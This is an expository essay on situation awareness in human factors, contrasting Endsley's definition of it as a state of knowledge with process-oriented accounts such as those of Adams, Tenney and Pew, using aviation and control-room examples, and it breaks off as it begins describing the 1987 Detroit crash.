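# Situation awareness as a state of knowledge and situation assessment as a process

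## The two terms and how they came to be separated

Situation awareness is a term from human factors, the study of how people work with machines and how to design machines for their operators. It means knowing what is going on. Flight instructors had the idea before researchers did. *A Review of Situation Awareness Literature Relevant to Pilot Surveillance Functions* (Uhlarik and Comerford, 2002) describes an old cockpit intuition that flights go well when the pilot "has the big picture" and badly when part of the picture is missing or wrong. In the 1980s psychologists began trying to define and measure this idea, at first mostly for military pilots. It then spread to air traffic control, nuclear control rooms, anaesthesia and fire fighting.

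Researchers have never agreed on what "situation awareness" means. Some use it for the knowledge an operator has at a given moment, others for the activity of acquiring and updating that knowledge, and some for both. A second term, "situation assessment", came into use for the activity, and much of the debate since then has been about whether to distinguish the two.

### Knowing, deciding and performing

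The operators in this literature run systems that keep changing whether or not anyone acts, and the standard example is a pilot. Adams and Pew (1990), in *Situational Awareness in the Commercial Aircraft Cockpit*, borrow a list of what a pilot must keep track of: the aircraft's location, performance, altitude, power setting and configuration, and its position relative to other aircraft. The pilot's knowledge of any of these can go out of date within seconds.

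A person who supervises automation has a similar problem but less to do. Mica Endsley, whose definition of situation awareness is the most widely cited, gives the example of a flexible manufacturing system, a factory line that runs largely under computer control. Its operator needs to know the state of the machines, the flow of parts and the backlogs, and to foresee where the next bottleneck will form. In a chapter in Gilson, Garland and Koonce's *Situational Awareness in Complex Systems* (1994), Endsley warns that automation may increase the need for awareness while making it harder to maintain. Operators who no longer work actively with the information are less likely to stay aware of it, and they then have trouble monitoring the process and taking it over when they must.

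Knowing the situation is separate from deciding what to do about it. Endsley illustrates this with the USS Vincennes, the American warship that shot down an airliner in 1988, killing everyone aboard. The crew's rule was to warn off a hostile aircraft and fire if it ignored the warning. On Endsley's reading of the accident reports, their decision followed properly from their false belief that the airliner was hostile. In her account, they believed this because identification signals were confusing and they lacked direct information about changes in altitude. Conversely, in earlier work quoted in Wiersma's *Assessing VTS operator situation awareness* (2006), Endsley notes that a pilot may understand perfectly well what is happening and still not know the right action, or be unable to carry it out.

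The outcome, good or bad, doesn't show whether the operator had situation awareness. Uhlarik and Comerford point out that someone may perform competently without it because an automated system is doing the work, or by coincidence. This matters most for people who supervise automation, who can have a spotless record for years while knowing very little about what the machine is doing.

### Endsley's definition and its three levels

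Endsley's definition dates from 1988. Situation awareness, as she defines it, is "the perception of the elements in the environment" across a given stretch of space and time, together with "the comprehension of their meaning" and "the projection of their status in the near future". She treats these as three levels, each building on the one before. Uhlarik and Comerford supply an example that runs through all of them, a pilot who is approaching dangerous terrain:

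- **Level 1, perception.** The pilot sees the terrain.
- **Level 2, comprehension.** The pilot recognises that the terrain is a hazard to this flight.
- **Level 3, projection.** The pilot estimates when the aircraft would hit the terrain, and therefore by when it has to turn.

The levels can distinguish a novice from an expert even when both perceive the same elements, because, as Endsley notes, the novice may be much worse at combining them. The elements differ from job to job, and she doesn't expect a pilot's list to resemble a factory operator's. Situation awareness also doesn't cover everything an operator knows. When Endsley and a colleague worked out what an air traffic controller must be aware of, they included the current positions of aircraft but left out the number of airports in the sector, because that number doesn't change from minute to minute.

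Endsley's definition is broader than the one many soldiers use. The National Research Council's *Situation Awareness* (1998), a chapter in a volume on modelling human behaviour for military simulations, observes that the military tends to use the term for only the positions of friendly and enemy forces, often without regard to their movement. In her scheme, that would be part of Level 1.

A few other terms recur in the debate. A schema is an organised body of knowledge that shapes what a person expects and looks for. A mental model is a person's understanding of how a system works, which lets them explain what it is doing and predict what it will do next. Working memory is the small store that holds what a person is currently thinking about. A person overseeing automation is out of the loop when they have lost track of what the automation is doing and what is happening around it.

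Several early writers called situation awareness a "mental model" of the world around the pilot. This blurs a useful difference between a pilot's understanding of how an autopilot works, which may last a whole career, and knowledge of which mode it is in now, which may be out of date in a minute. "Situational awareness" is a variant of the same term. People who evaluate AI models also use it in a different sense, for a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances, such as whether it is being tested.

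### Knowledge or activity: the early definitions

At least five definitions of situation awareness date from 1988. In one of them, Regal, Rogers and Boucek wrote that the pilot has "an integrated understanding" of the factors that contribute to flying safely in normal or abnormal conditions. Four years later, Tenney, Adams, Pew, Huggins and Rogers compared this definition with Endsley's in a contractor report for NASA, *A Principled Approach to the Measurement of Situation Awareness in Commercial Aviation*. They argued that Regal and colleagues stressed knowledge, which is a product, while Endsley's definition, which begins with perception, stressed the process by which a pilot gains that knowledge.

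This is odd, because Endsley became the best-known advocate of the view that situation awareness is a state of knowledge and that the process needs another name. Part of the problem is that "perception", "comprehension" and "projection" can each mean an act or its result, much as "translation" can mean the translator's work or the finished text. The 1988 sentence doesn't make clear which she meant. A decade after the NASA report, Uhlarik and Comerford also pointed out that Endsley wants measures to exclude the processes by which people achieve awareness, although her own definition names perceiving, comprehending and projecting. This seems right as a criticism of the wording, but it is a much weaker criticism of the theory, since one can restate the three levels without loss as things the pilot knows: that there is terrain ahead, that it is dangerous, and when the aircraft would reach it.

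Tenney and colleagues described the product as the state of awareness with respect to information and knowledge, and the process as the series of mental activities that the operator carries out. They thought both types of definition captured an understanding of what events mean and an ability to anticipate the consequences of acting or failing to act. They then connected product and process through the perceptual cycle, a theory in which people's knowledge guides where they look, and what they find changes that knowledge.

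Martin Fracker had already distinguished the two terms. The *Proceedings of the Human Factors Society 32nd Annual Meeting* (1988) list his paper as "A Theory of Situation Assessment: Implications for Measuring Situation Awareness". In keeping with that title, he defined awareness as "the knowledge that results when attention is allocated to a zone of interest", which makes it the result of an activity. The distinction was easy to lose, though. Lloyd Hitchcock's opening paper in Gilson and colleagues cites the same five pages by Fracker as "A theory of situation awareness", with "awareness" in place of "assessment".

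Richard Pew, who co-wrote the NASA report, makes the division explicit in the same volume. For a one-sentence definition, he offers Endsley's. He then calls the process of achieving awareness "situational assessment" and the resulting awareness its product, and he keeps both terms for practical reasons. Assessment takes effort, which competes with the crew's other tasks, while the awareness it produces governs how well they perform. Training crews, or finding out why some people are better at this than others, mainly requires studying the assessment, while designing a cockpit requires understanding both.

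Wiersma records that Endsley adopted the same pair of terms in 1994. By 1998 the National Research Council had distinguished situation awareness, a state of knowledge, from situation assessment, the process of achieving that state. It also complained that both terms are shortened to "SA", so a reader may not know which one the writer means.

### How evenly the field divided

Researchers agreed on the labels but not on the definition of situation awareness. In *Situation Awareness* (Vidulich, Dominguez and colleagues, 1994), the US Air Force researcher Cynthia Dominguez collected fifteen published definitions and identified what each one described. Fracker's definition clearly describes awareness as knowledge. The plainest definition of awareness as an activity is from Companion, Corso, Kass and Herschler (1990), who call it a skilled behaviour, "the ability to extract, integrate, assess,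 and act upon task-relevant information". Their definition also includes action, which Endsley would exclude from awareness.

The word "ability" in that definition reflects a further ambiguity. Five of the fifteen definitions used it, and Dominguez saw that people were describing situation awareness both as a talent that a pilot either has or lacks and as a condition that a pilot may reach on one flight and lose on the next. Armed services care about the talent because they want to select for it, but Dominguez left it out of her own definition. A gifted pilot who is tired, upset or out of practice may fail to achieve awareness on a particular flight, so having the ability is not the same as being aware.

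The definition she proposed instead mainly describes a process, in which a pilot continuously extracts information, integrates it into a coherent mental picture, and uses that picture to direct further perception and anticipate events. The picture is one stage in this continuing activity. This definition makes it hard to say how much awareness a pilot has at a given moment without also saying what the pilot has been doing for the past few minutes.

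In a larger count in 2001, Breton and Rousseau classified 26 definitions and found them evenly divided between awareness as a state and awareness as a process. Neither side can therefore claim to be following normal usage. The split is weaker evidence of what the definers believed. Endsley's sentence shows how easily a definition meant as a state can be read as a process, so some of the disagreement in the count is probably about wording. A scheme with two classes also has no obvious place for definitions that describe a talent.

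### What depends on the choice

Some of the disagreement over definitions affects research, because researchers design studies around them. Vidulich and colleagues include Dominguez's warning that each definition may lead to different experiments and measures. A researcher who defines awareness as knowledge would naturally ask the pilot what is ahead and check the answer, while one who defines it as an activity would rather record where and when the pilot looked. A pilot can do well on either measure and badly on the other. There are now so many measures that *Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026) reviews the systematic reviews of them.

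The definition also affects what counts as a failure. Suppose two pilots are flying towards a ridge that neither knows about. One studied the chart but misread it, and the other never looked at it. They have failed in the same way if judged by what they know, but quite differently if judged by what they did, and they need different remedies. Pew, in Gilson and colleagues, thinks it unfair to judge a crew against more than an "obtainable ideal", which is limited to what was available to them and within human capacity. He separates this from the ideal awareness that experts can work out at leisure or after the fact.

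People who oversee automation are the hardest to judge fairly. A control room operator may scan every display on schedule and still not know that the system has begun to drift, perhaps because the displays did not show it. Another may rarely look at the displays and happen to know exactly what the system is doing. An investigator who asks whether the operator "had situation awareness" could mean the watching or the knowledge, and whether the investigator blames the operator or the designer of the displays may depend on which one is meant.

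## Endsley's case for defining situation awareness as a state

In *Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems*, a 1995 article in *Human Factors* that became the standard statement of her theory, Endsley distinguishes situation awareness, as "a state of knowledge, from the processes used to achieve that state" (p. 36). She calls those processes situation assessment. When an investigator asks whether an operator "had situation awareness", Endsley takes the question to be about what the operator knew.

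Fracker and Pew had used the terms "situation awareness" and "situation assessment" before Endsley. She added a reason to distinguish them: the processes of assessment may vary widely between people and contexts. If they do, a researcher who knows how an operator assessed a situation can't be sure what the operator concluded.

Endsley reserves the term "situation awareness" for the state of knowledge, but she still treats the processes that produce it as important. Much of her 1995 article is about attention, working memory, goals, and the way mental models and schemas help experienced people recognise a situation quickly. She needs all of this to explain how people come to have situation awareness.

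Endsley's definition is still widely used. A 2026 scoping review, *'Situation awareness' in midwifery practice*, found that four of the six primary research studies it covered took their definition from her model. But the theoretical commentaries it covered still differed on whether situation awareness is a cognitive state or a cognitive process.

### The argument

Endsley gave a fuller version of her reasoning in *Situation Awareness Analysis and Measurement*, a volume she edited with Daniel Garland in 2000. Taken together, the 1995 and 2000 texts contain an argument that runs roughly like this:

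1. People can reach the same knowledge by different processes.
2. People can go through the same process and end up with different knowledge.
3. Operators decide what to do on the basis of what they know, however they came to know it.
4. A designer needs a way of judging a display that doesn't depend on how each operator happens to use it.

She concludes that the knowledge should have its own name and its own measure.

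People can reach the same knowledge in different ways. Suppose two air traffic controllers both know that an aircraft is descending through 9,000 feet. One read the altitude off the radar display, and the other heard the pilot report it. A researcher who tracked their eyes would find that the second controller never looked at the altitude, and might wrongly conclude that this controller didn't know it. How often this happens depends on the job. If everyone in a control room gathered information in the same way and always understood it, watching them would be about as informative as questioning them.

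The claim that the same process can produce different knowledge is less straightforward, because interpretation is also part of situation assessment. Two pilots may look at the same autopilot indicator for the same length of time, and one may misread it because he expects a different mode. Endsley attributes such differences to how people comprehend and project what they have seen, and to the mental models and schemas they bring to it. But if the two pilots interpreted the indicator differently, they went through different processes, even though they looked at the same thing.

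The claim is therefore sound if "process" means gathering information, which is how Endsley explains the word when she makes this argument in 2000. It is doubtful if "process" means everything that happens between looking and reaching a conclusion, because it is then hard to see what, other than prior knowledge, would make the pilots' conclusions differ. So the argument gives a good reason not to infer what people know from where they look, but a much weaker reason to think that knowledge can vary independently of assessment as a whole.

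### Whether awareness explains decisions

Endsley claims that what operators know causes them to decide as they do. The Vincennes case fits this claim, since on her account the crew had a sound rule but a false belief. The claim fits some actions less well. A practised driver may brake before forming any belief he could report, and Endsley's 1995 article accepts that skilled people do some things automatically. Her claim is most plausible for decisions that leave time to consider the situation, such as whether to divert a flight or shut down a reactor.

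John Flach raised a more general worry in *Situation Awareness: Proceed with Caution* (Flach, 1995). Drawing on the psychologist Benton Underwood, he distinguished using "situation awareness" to describe a phenomenon from using it to name a cause of behaviour, and he thought the second use needed more care. Charles Billings explained the danger in his commentary for Garland and Endsley (1995), *Experimental Analysis and Measurement of Situation Awareness*, the proceedings of a conference that year. He advised against using situation awareness to explain human error at all, because the explanation is circular. An investigator says that a crew flew into a hill because they had lost situation awareness, and the only evidence of that loss is the crash.

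Endsley's definition can avoid this circularity. If situation awareness is knowledge, a researcher can ask crews about the terrain before anything goes wrong and later check whether those who didn't know about it were the ones who flew too low. This makes the explanation falsifiable, unlike the circular version. After an accident, an investigator usually can't run this test and has to piece together what the crew knew from recordings and instrument data, so Billings's warning applies most strongly to accident investigations.

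Billings also held that situation awareness is an abstraction and that nobody can measure an abstraction. In the same commentary, published in Garland and Endsley, he accepted that investigators can evaluate both how an operator acquires awareness and the resulting state of awareness. Endsley's argument requires only that investigators can check whether an operator knows particular facts. Billings's two statements are compatible if he was objecting to measuring a single quantity called "situation awareness" and not to such checks.

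### What a designer needs

Suppose a designer adds a warning tone that sounds when pressure in a tank rises too far, and operators soon stop checking the pressure gauge. They may now know more about the situation, because the tone alerts them at once and they have time to watch other things. They may also know less, if they no longer notice a slow rise that stays below the threshold. A measure of how often they look at the gauge would show a decline in both cases, so the designer couldn't use it to tell which had happened.

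Billings's commentary shows how a designer could use this kind of criterion. He takes Pew's comparison between ideal, attainable and actual awareness and diagnoses each gap differently. If expert operators consistently know less than the available information would allow, either the displays present and combine that information badly or the operators need better training. If even a perfect observer who absorbed all the available information would know too little, the information isn't reaching the operator in a usable form.

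Billings thinks that in complex systems this second shortfall usually occurs because nobody made the information available. The designer may not have thought the operator would need it, or may have withheld it on purpose to keep the operator from interfering. Billings considers this deliberate withholding an important reason why automation is opaque. The comparison works only because all three of its terms refer to knowledge. An investigator who assessed only how diligently someone watched such a system would miss this shortfall.

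A designer still can't ignore the process. After finding that operators don't know the pressure, the designer needs to find out whether they failed to look, misread the gauge, or read it correctly and forgot. Endsley argues that the designer has to establish what operators know first, because otherwise the designer can't tell which ways of looking are good.

### Facts and choices about words

The first three claims in Endsley's argument are empirical. Researchers could find that operators in some job all acquire their knowledge in the same way, or that this knowledge has little effect on their decisions. The claim about designers is practical and depends on what the designer is trying to achieve.

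Endsley's decision to reserve the term "situation awareness" for the state of knowledge is a stipulation, which no experiment could show to be false. None of the four claims is about what the term should mean, so a researcher could accept them all and still use it for the whole activity, calling the knowledge its product. That would be close to Dominguez's definition.

There are still reasons to prefer defining situation awareness as a state. Pilots talk about losing situation awareness, which treats it as something they have rather than something they do. "Situation assessment" already sounds like the name of an activity, so it can serve as the label for the process. And a reader who sees "improved situation awareness" in a study should be able to tell whether the participants knew more or looked around more. These seem like good reasons to me, though they are matters of convenience.

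A stipulated definition can also be bad, for instance if it singles out something that can't be separated from its surroundings or leaves out what people most want to understand. Critics have said that Endsley's definition does both. In *Situation Awareness Misconceptions and Misunderstandings* (Endsley, 2015), she replied that recent criticisms of her model rest on misunderstandings of it. Christopher Wickens, an engineering psychologist known for his work on attention, wrote a commentary on her article, *Situation Awareness: Its Applications and Its Fuzzy Dichotomies* (Wickens, 2015). He strongly endorsed situation awareness as useful in applied work and agreed with her about these fallacies.

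### Whether the three levels are themselves processes

Restating the three levels as things the operator knows answers the complaint that their names describe activities. But a critic may still suspect that the levels are stages of processing that information passes through in a fixed order.

Endsley rejects that reading. She replies that the levels ascend in the sense that someone who can project the situation understands it better than someone who has only perceived its parts, but that the mind doesn't have to go through them in order. An operator can understand the overall situation while missing some details, fill the gaps with what a mental model suggests is likely, and use that understanding to decide which details to look for. For example, a controller who knows an airline's usual route may correctly expect an aircraft to turn north at the next waypoint before looking up its flight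 plan. This is easier to explain if the levels are kinds of knowledge than if Level 3 is the last stage of a process.

The reply works, though Endsley's own publications haven't always used consistent language. *‘Situation awareness’ in midwifery practice* quotes a definition from a paper by Wright and colleagues, including Endsley. The definition begins with a person's perception and comprehension and ends with "the ability to project future events". An ability is different from both a process and a state of current knowledge, since a pilot keeps the ability to project future events while asleep.

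The slip is understandable, because projection fits less easily into a state of knowledge than the other levels do. Suppose a pilot has not thought about when the fuel will fall to its reserve level, but could work it out within a second of being asked. It's unclear whether the pilot knew the answer before the question. If we say yes, the state includes whatever the pilot could quickly work out, and it begins to look like an ability. If we say no, the question produced the knowledge it was meant to detect. This is awkward for any method that asks operators what they know, including Endsley's own, in which the experimenter freezes a simulation to question them. Wickens named projection (Level 3) as one of three aspects of situation awareness that needed more discussion, citing its importance and its challenges.

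### Knowledge at an instant

Operators' awareness has to change as their situations change, but a definition that refers to what someone knows at a given moment can seem to treat that awareness as a series of fixed states.

Endsley anticipated the objection in 1995, when she wrote that people build up situation awareness over time and that what they know at any one moment includes facts about the past and the future. A controller may know at noon that two aircraft are 20 miles apart, that the gap has been closing for five minutes, and that it will be too small in another four. The controller knows all of this at one instant, though most of it is about change. Similarly, a car has a speed at any instant, even though speed is the rate at which its position changes. *Let's put a person back into Cyber-Physical-Social research*, a 2025 paper on mental models, quotes Endsley's description of situation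 awareness as an "ongoing state of knowledge". The word "ongoing" makes it clear that she doesn't think an operator reaches the state once and then keeps it.

This answers the objection that a state can't contain anything dynamic, but a single measurement of the state is still not very useful for predicting what comes next. Two controllers could know exactly the same things at noon, one from checking the display every few seconds and the other from an excellent briefing at the start of a shift. If the second controller isn't watching the display yet, their situation awareness is equal at noon on Endsley's definition but probably won't be five minutes later.

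Endsley can fairly say that her theory covers the difference, since she counts maintaining situation awareness as part of situation assessment. But then anyone who wants to predict how an operator will cope over the next few minutes has to measure the state repeatedly or look at the process as well. This matters more when the situation changes quickly. The person in charge of a slowly warming storage tank can go much longer than a fighter pilot without checking the situation and still be right about it.

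### When knowledge directs the search

A controller who expects two aircraft to conflict will watch them more closely than the others, as the perceptual cycle predicts. If the state helps produce the process, and the process produces the next state, giving them separate names may seem artificial. *Measuring Situation Awareness* reports that several critics have faulted the three levels for oversimplifying processes that are adaptive and intertwined. Flach had already stressed in 1995 that perception, decision and action are closely coupled.

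Endsley agrees that situation awareness and situation assessment influence each other. Her 1995 model lets current awareness guide attention, and in 2015 she rejected the charge that the model isn't cyclical. She can add that two things may affect each other without being the same. The temperature of a room determines when the heating comes on, and the heating changes the temperature, but a thermometer measures only the temperature.

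That is enough to defend the distinction logically, but the state and the process can be hard to separate in practice. The controller's expectation of a conflict is part of her Level 3 knowledge, and it also keeps her watching the two aircraft. Endsley can assign the content of the expectation to the state and the watching to the process, but an experimenter would have trouble changing the expectation without also changing the watching. A display that gives controllers better projections will also change where they look, and if they then perform better, it will be hard to say which change was responsible.

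I doubt that Flach's disagreement with Endsley comes from a misunderstanding. He could accept every feedback loop in her model and still think it starts from the wrong place. In *Situation Awareness: Context Matters!* (Flach, 2015), his commentary on her article, he contrasts what he calls a dyadic view, which concentrates on structures in the mind and tends to treat mind and matter as separate systems, with a triadic view, which treats the mind as a means of adapting to what situations demand.

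Endsley and Flach differ less than they first appear to. Endsley begins by working out what the job requires a person to know, and then compares the operator's knowledge with the actual situation, so her account includes the demands of the situation from the start. But she uses those demands as a standard for judging knowledge, which is still her subject, whereas Flach's subject is the fit between a person and a situation. A more accurate reading of Endsley's model wouldn't remove that difference.

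### What the definition leaves out

Endsley uses "situation awareness" only for knowledge of a changing situation. In 1995 she explicitly excluded knowledge of doctrine, rules, procedures and checklists, which operators need to make good decisions but which stays much the same from day to day. For example, a pilot who can recite the engine fire checklist still lacks situation awareness if he or she doesn't know that an engine is on fire.

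The boundary between situation awareness and background knowledge isn't sharp, because some facts change slowly. The status of a runway closed for a fortnight changes less often than an aircraft's position but more often than the number of airports in a sector. Wickens linked a related distinction, between long-term and working memory, to the "bandwidth of change", or how rapidly a situation changes. A controller can learn about the closed runway on Monday and rely on long-term memory for the rest of the week, but must constantly update the aircraft's altitude. Endsley doesn't limit situation awareness to what is in working memory. Such a limit would restrict it to a handful of items and exclude the runway. The boundary therefore depends partly on how fast the situation changes.

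Her definition also leaves out decisions. Suppose two pilots are approaching the same thunderstorm. They agree about its position, its severity and how much fuel they have. One diverts, and the other carries on because he is more willing to take risks or more anxious about arriving late. They have the same situation awareness but make different choices. A better weather display would not help the second pilot, because he already knows what it would show him. Endsley wants to keep situation awareness separate from decisions because different things influence them and they call for different remedies.

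Another of the three aspects Wickens singled out was the distinction between awareness and what he called "decision/choice/action", and the title of his commentary describes the dichotomies in this field as fuzzy. The thunderstorm shows one reason this distinction might be fuzzy. At Level 2, a pilot has to understand what the storm means for the flight. Whether it is a hazard depends partly on how much risk the pilot thinks acceptable, and judging that is already part of choosing what to do. The two pilots agree on the storm's location and strength but may disagree about whether it is dangerous.

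Endsley also distinguishes situation awareness from performance, since in her view good awareness makes good performance more likely but doesn't guarantee it. Her 1995 article cites her earlier study of simulated air combat, in which pilots' awareness was related to their performance only among those with the skill to use what they knew. Some pilots with poor awareness avoided poor results because they realised that they had lost track and flew more cautiously. They knew that their picture of the situation was unreliable, but Endsley's definition, read strictly, doesn't count this as situation awareness because it is knowledge about themselves and not about the elements in the environment.

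## Adams, Tenney and Pew on product and process together

Marilyn Adams, Yvette Tenney and Richard Pew use "situation awareness" for both the state of knowledge and the process of acquiring it. They use the term more broadly than Endsley does and, unlike her, focus mostly on how pilots come to know things. Summaries of the debate sometimes pair Endsley with the state and, unfairly, Adams and her colleagues with only the process.

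### How the view developed

The work began with *Situational Awareness in the Commercial Aircraft Cockpit*, in which Adams and Pew already distinguish product from process. They describe the product as "having the right kind of information in one's head when needed", and the process as the work of achieving that. Most of their paper is about the process, which may be how the simplification arose. But they say they study the process in order to assess and improve the product, which requires understanding how pilots achieve it.

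Adams, Tenney and Pew also think that a pilot's knowledge and the process of acquiring it affect each other. An expert pilot knows more than a novice, so the expert is better at anticipating what will matter next and takes in new information more easily.

In 1990 Adams and Pew supported this with a theory of how people understand what they read, without mentioning the perceptual cycle. The cycle appears in their 1992 NASA report with Tenney and two others, which also proposed ways of measuring awareness. In their 1995 article in *Human Factors*, Adams, Tenney and Pew fitted the theory of reading into the cycle. See and Kuperman (1997) describe the combined theory in detail in *Information Warfare*, a US Air Force review of 17 models of how people process information.

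### One turn of the perceptual cycle

The psychologist Ulric Neisser proposed the perceptual cycle in 1976 to show how memory, perception and action depend on one another. In his account, a person's schema of the present environment directs exploration, which samples the available information, and the sample modifies the schema.

For example, a pilot who has set the autopilot to level off at 10,000 feet expects the descent to stop soon, so she looks at the altimeter as the aircraft gets close. It reads 9,800 feet and is still falling. This doesn't fit her expectation, and she begins to suspect that the autopilot is in the wrong mode. That completes one turn of the cycle, and the next begins when her suspicion leads her to check the mode indicator. If she had forgotten about levelling off, she would have had less reason to look at the altimeter just then, and the same reading would have meant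 less to her.

Neisser added a wider loop for cases where people find something they had no reason to expect or fail to find what they were looking for. This loop draws on a person's general knowledge of the world and includes actions that bring in new information. For instance, the pilot might radio the controller to ask for the assigned altitude.

The cycle is still used. Plant, in *Human Performance in the Spotlight*, applies it to pilots' decisions and to "automation surprise", in which an automated system does something its operators didn't expect. Smith and Hancock also drew on the cycle but reached a different view of what awareness is.

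### Is the state of a cycle a process?

Adams, Tenney and Pew use the perceptual cycle to define situation awareness as both a product and a process. See and Kuperman report that they define the product as the state of the active schema and the process as "the state of the perceptual cycle at any given moment".

The first half of this is close to Endsley's definition, since the active schema contains what the pilot thinks is going on. The second half is odd because it treats a process as the state of something at a given moment, although a process takes time. The state of the pilot's cycle as she reads the altimeter would include what she expects, where she is looking and what she has just read. That is more than her schema includes, but it still describes only a single moment.

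Taken literally, the statement describes two states, and the product is part of the process. See and Kuperman, however, like the 1992 report, also describe the process as a set of mental activities. These take time and are much the same activities that Endsley calls situation assessment. Perhaps "the state of the cycle" loosely means how the cycle is running, such as whether the pilot is looking around widely or has fixed on one instrument. That would be a fact about a process, though an observer would have to watch the pilot for a while to discover it.

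### What "interdependent" means

A small notation makes the relation between product and process easier to see, though Adams and her colleagues don't use it.

$$s_t = L(K_t, G_t, W_t)$$

$$K_{t+1} = U(K_t, s_t)$$

Here $K_t$ is what the pilot knows at time $t$, $G_t$ is what she is trying to do, and $W_t$ is the actual situation. $L$ stands for looking or listening, and $s_t$ is the sample of information she gets by doing so. $U$ stands for updating, which turns her present knowledge and the new sample into her knowledge at the next moment, $K_{t+1}$.

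The product is the state of knowledge, $K$, and the process is the looking and updating that go on over time. The two are interdependent because each line uses a result from the other, so predicting her knowledge several steps ahead requires both.

Product and process are still distinct, because at any one step either can vary while the other stays the same. They are therefore easiest to separate over a short interval. Two pilots who know the same things may look in different places because they have different goals, one flying and the other handling the radio. Conversely, an instructor can have two students who know different things look at the same gauge. After a few more steps, the pilots know different things because they looked in different places, and the students start looking in different places because they understood the gauge differently.

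The notation also shows how a false belief can last. The actual situation, $W_t$, affects what the pilot knows only through the samples she takes. If she wrongly believes she has already done something, she may have no reason to check and so keep believing it.

The notation leaves out how easily the pilot can bring each piece of knowledge to mind. Adams and her colleagues discuss this at length.

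### Four kinds of memory

Pilots seem to draw on much knowledge at once, yet psychologists have traditionally put the capacity of short-term memory at about seven items. Adams and Pew explain that the experiments behind this figure typically used unrelated and often meaningless items. A pilot's knowledge is richly connected, so one item in mind can give access to many others.

For the details they turn to Anthony Sanford and Simon Garrod, who studied how people understand written text. A reader who comes to the word "he" doesn't search through every man he or she has ever heard of. As See and Kuperman explain, the reader looks first among the people and events that the text is currently about, and searches further only if that fails. Sanford and Garrod distinguish four stores of memory, which Adams and Pew apply to the cockpit:

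- **Explicit focus** holds the few things that the pilot is thinking about now, each of which points to a larger body of knowledge. A pilot who is following the glideslope, the radio beam that marks the correct path down to the runway, readily notices a change in its indicator.
- **Implicit focus** holds the rest of what the pilot knows about the current situation. The same pilot isn't thinking about the engines, but will quickly notice if they sound wrong for a landing.
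- **Long-term episodic memory** holds a record of this flight so far. It might include a controller's remark, twenty minutes ago, that one of the taxiways was closed.
- **Long-term semantic memory** holds the general knowledge that the pilot has built up over a lifetime, such as how the hydraulic system works.

The examples for the first two stores come from Adams and Pew. They call the other two stores latent because a pilot can bring their contents to mind only with considerable effort or a strong cue. This is why a pilot who is about to touch down would find it hard to deal with a message about something else. In the 1995 theory, explicit and implicit focus together replace Neisser's schema of the present environment, and the two latent stores replace the general knowledge in his wider loop.

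It's unclear whether a pilot who has stopped thinking about the closed taxiway is still aware of it. Adams and Pew say they use "situational awareness" only for a pilot's active or working knowledge, which would exclude the closure. But they also describe the product as having the right information in one's head when needed, and the pilot may well remember the closure on reaching the taxiway. Endsley could count this knowledge too, since she doesn't limit awareness to working memory. The two sides can therefore disagree about what the state includes, as well as about whether the process should share its name.

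The evidence for these four stores came from studies of reading, and Adams and Pew report no experiment with pilots. They acknowledge that flying differs from reading, because writers organise a text so that readers can follow it, whereas events in a cockpit may arrive in no helpful order and the pilot has to work out which ones matter. Their account of the cockpit is best treated as a set of plausible predictions.

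### The queue of waiting tasks

A pilot landing in a storm has to monitor the descent and airspeed, run a checklist, set the flaps, watch the co-pilot, look out for traffic and answer the radio. Adams and Pew hold that people can consciously think about only one thing at a time. The other tasks must wait in a queue that the pilot has to remember.

Keeping track of waiting tasks is harder for a pilot than remembering a shopping list. The pilot can't simply take the tasks in the order they arrived, because some are more urgent or important than others, and their priorities change during the flight. The pilot also needs to remember what each task involves and how much of it is done. Adams and Pew cite memory research which found that keeping a list in mind takes effort, keeping it in order takes more, and reordering it along the way takes more still.

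New information adds to this work. When a message about a runway change interrupts a pilot who is programming the flight computer, she has to stop and think about what it means before she can tell whether it is urgent. If she thinks about it carefully, she may lose her place in the programming and have to repeat some steps, but she is more likely to misjudge the message if she gives it only a moment.

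Pew later stressed that situation assessment competes with the pilot's other work. He and Adams classify achieving awareness as a kind of mental workload. A new display might give pilots more information but still make them fly worse if reading it takes too much of their attention. An experimenter who measured only what the pilots knew would miss this effect.

The argument requires only that attention is limited and that assessment uses some of it, not that people can think about only one thing at a time. How much attention assessment uses depends on how familiar the situation is. Adams and Pew think experienced people can recognise and respond to a familiar pattern almost automatically, while a new situation takes slow, deliberate thought. Assessment therefore takes the most attention when something strange is happening, which is also when it matters most that a pilot gets it right.

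The 1995 theory, as See and Kuperman describe it, also predicts how interruptions can cause errors. If the interruption uses the same knowledge as the original task but in an incompatible way, the pilot may confuse the two. For example, a pilot who is entering one altitude and hears a controller give another might enter the wrong one. If the interruption needs quite different knowledge, it pushes the original task out of explicit focus, and the pilot may forget where she was in that task.

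The theory is less informative about which task a pilot will choose next. In 1990 Adams and Pew offered several possibilities, including that people tend to switch when they have just finished part of a task and that urgent tasks attract attention. But they warned that two urgent tasks at once might stop a pilot from concentrating on either. By 1995 the theory was that pilots choose tasks by how urgent they judge them to be, which does not explain how they judge urgency when they are short of time. See and Kuperman reviewed 17 models in the field and found no effective account of deciding or acting in any of them.

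Automation changes the queue but does not eliminate it. A conventional airliner cockpit could have up to 400 gauges and instruments, which the newer "glass cockpits" of the time replaced with about six screens and a set of flight computers. Adams and Pew quote a pilot who said of the older cockpits that "the workload was high but you were always aware of what's going on". In their view, the new cockpits gave pilots less to do by hand but required more discipline and thought of them as overseers. They distinguish between using the flight computer to plan a descent and trying to work out how to operate it. They call trying to work out how to operate it diversionary, because the pilot is then thinking about the computer instead of the flight.

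### Actual and ideal awareness

Adams and Pew noticed that people use "situational awareness" both for what a pilot knows and for what the pilot ought to know. They call these actual and ideal awareness. Ideal awareness is the information and understanding the pilot should have or, after an accident, should have had. They decided to use "situational awareness" only for the actual kind, reasoning that awareness belongs to people and not to the environment.

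This lets an investigator describe a shortfall without saying that awareness was "in" the cockpit and the crew missed it. The display showed information, which the crew may or may not have known. The ideal also includes an internal model of the flight, so a pilot who reads every instrument correctly can still fall short of it by not understanding what the readings mean together.

The word "should" is the weak point, because it's easy to say what the crew should have been thinking about after a crash, when everyone knows which of several hundred facts mattered. Adams and Pew don't say how to choose those facts without hindsight. Pew later added the more modest standard of what a crew could have obtained.

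### The crash at Detroit

On 16 August 1987, Northwest Airlines flight 255 took off from Detroit for Phoenix with retracted flaps and slats, the movable wing surfaces that give an aircraft extra lift at low speed. The plane hit a light pole in a car rental lot just beyond the airport and broke up. The crash killed 154 of the 155 people on board and two on the ground.

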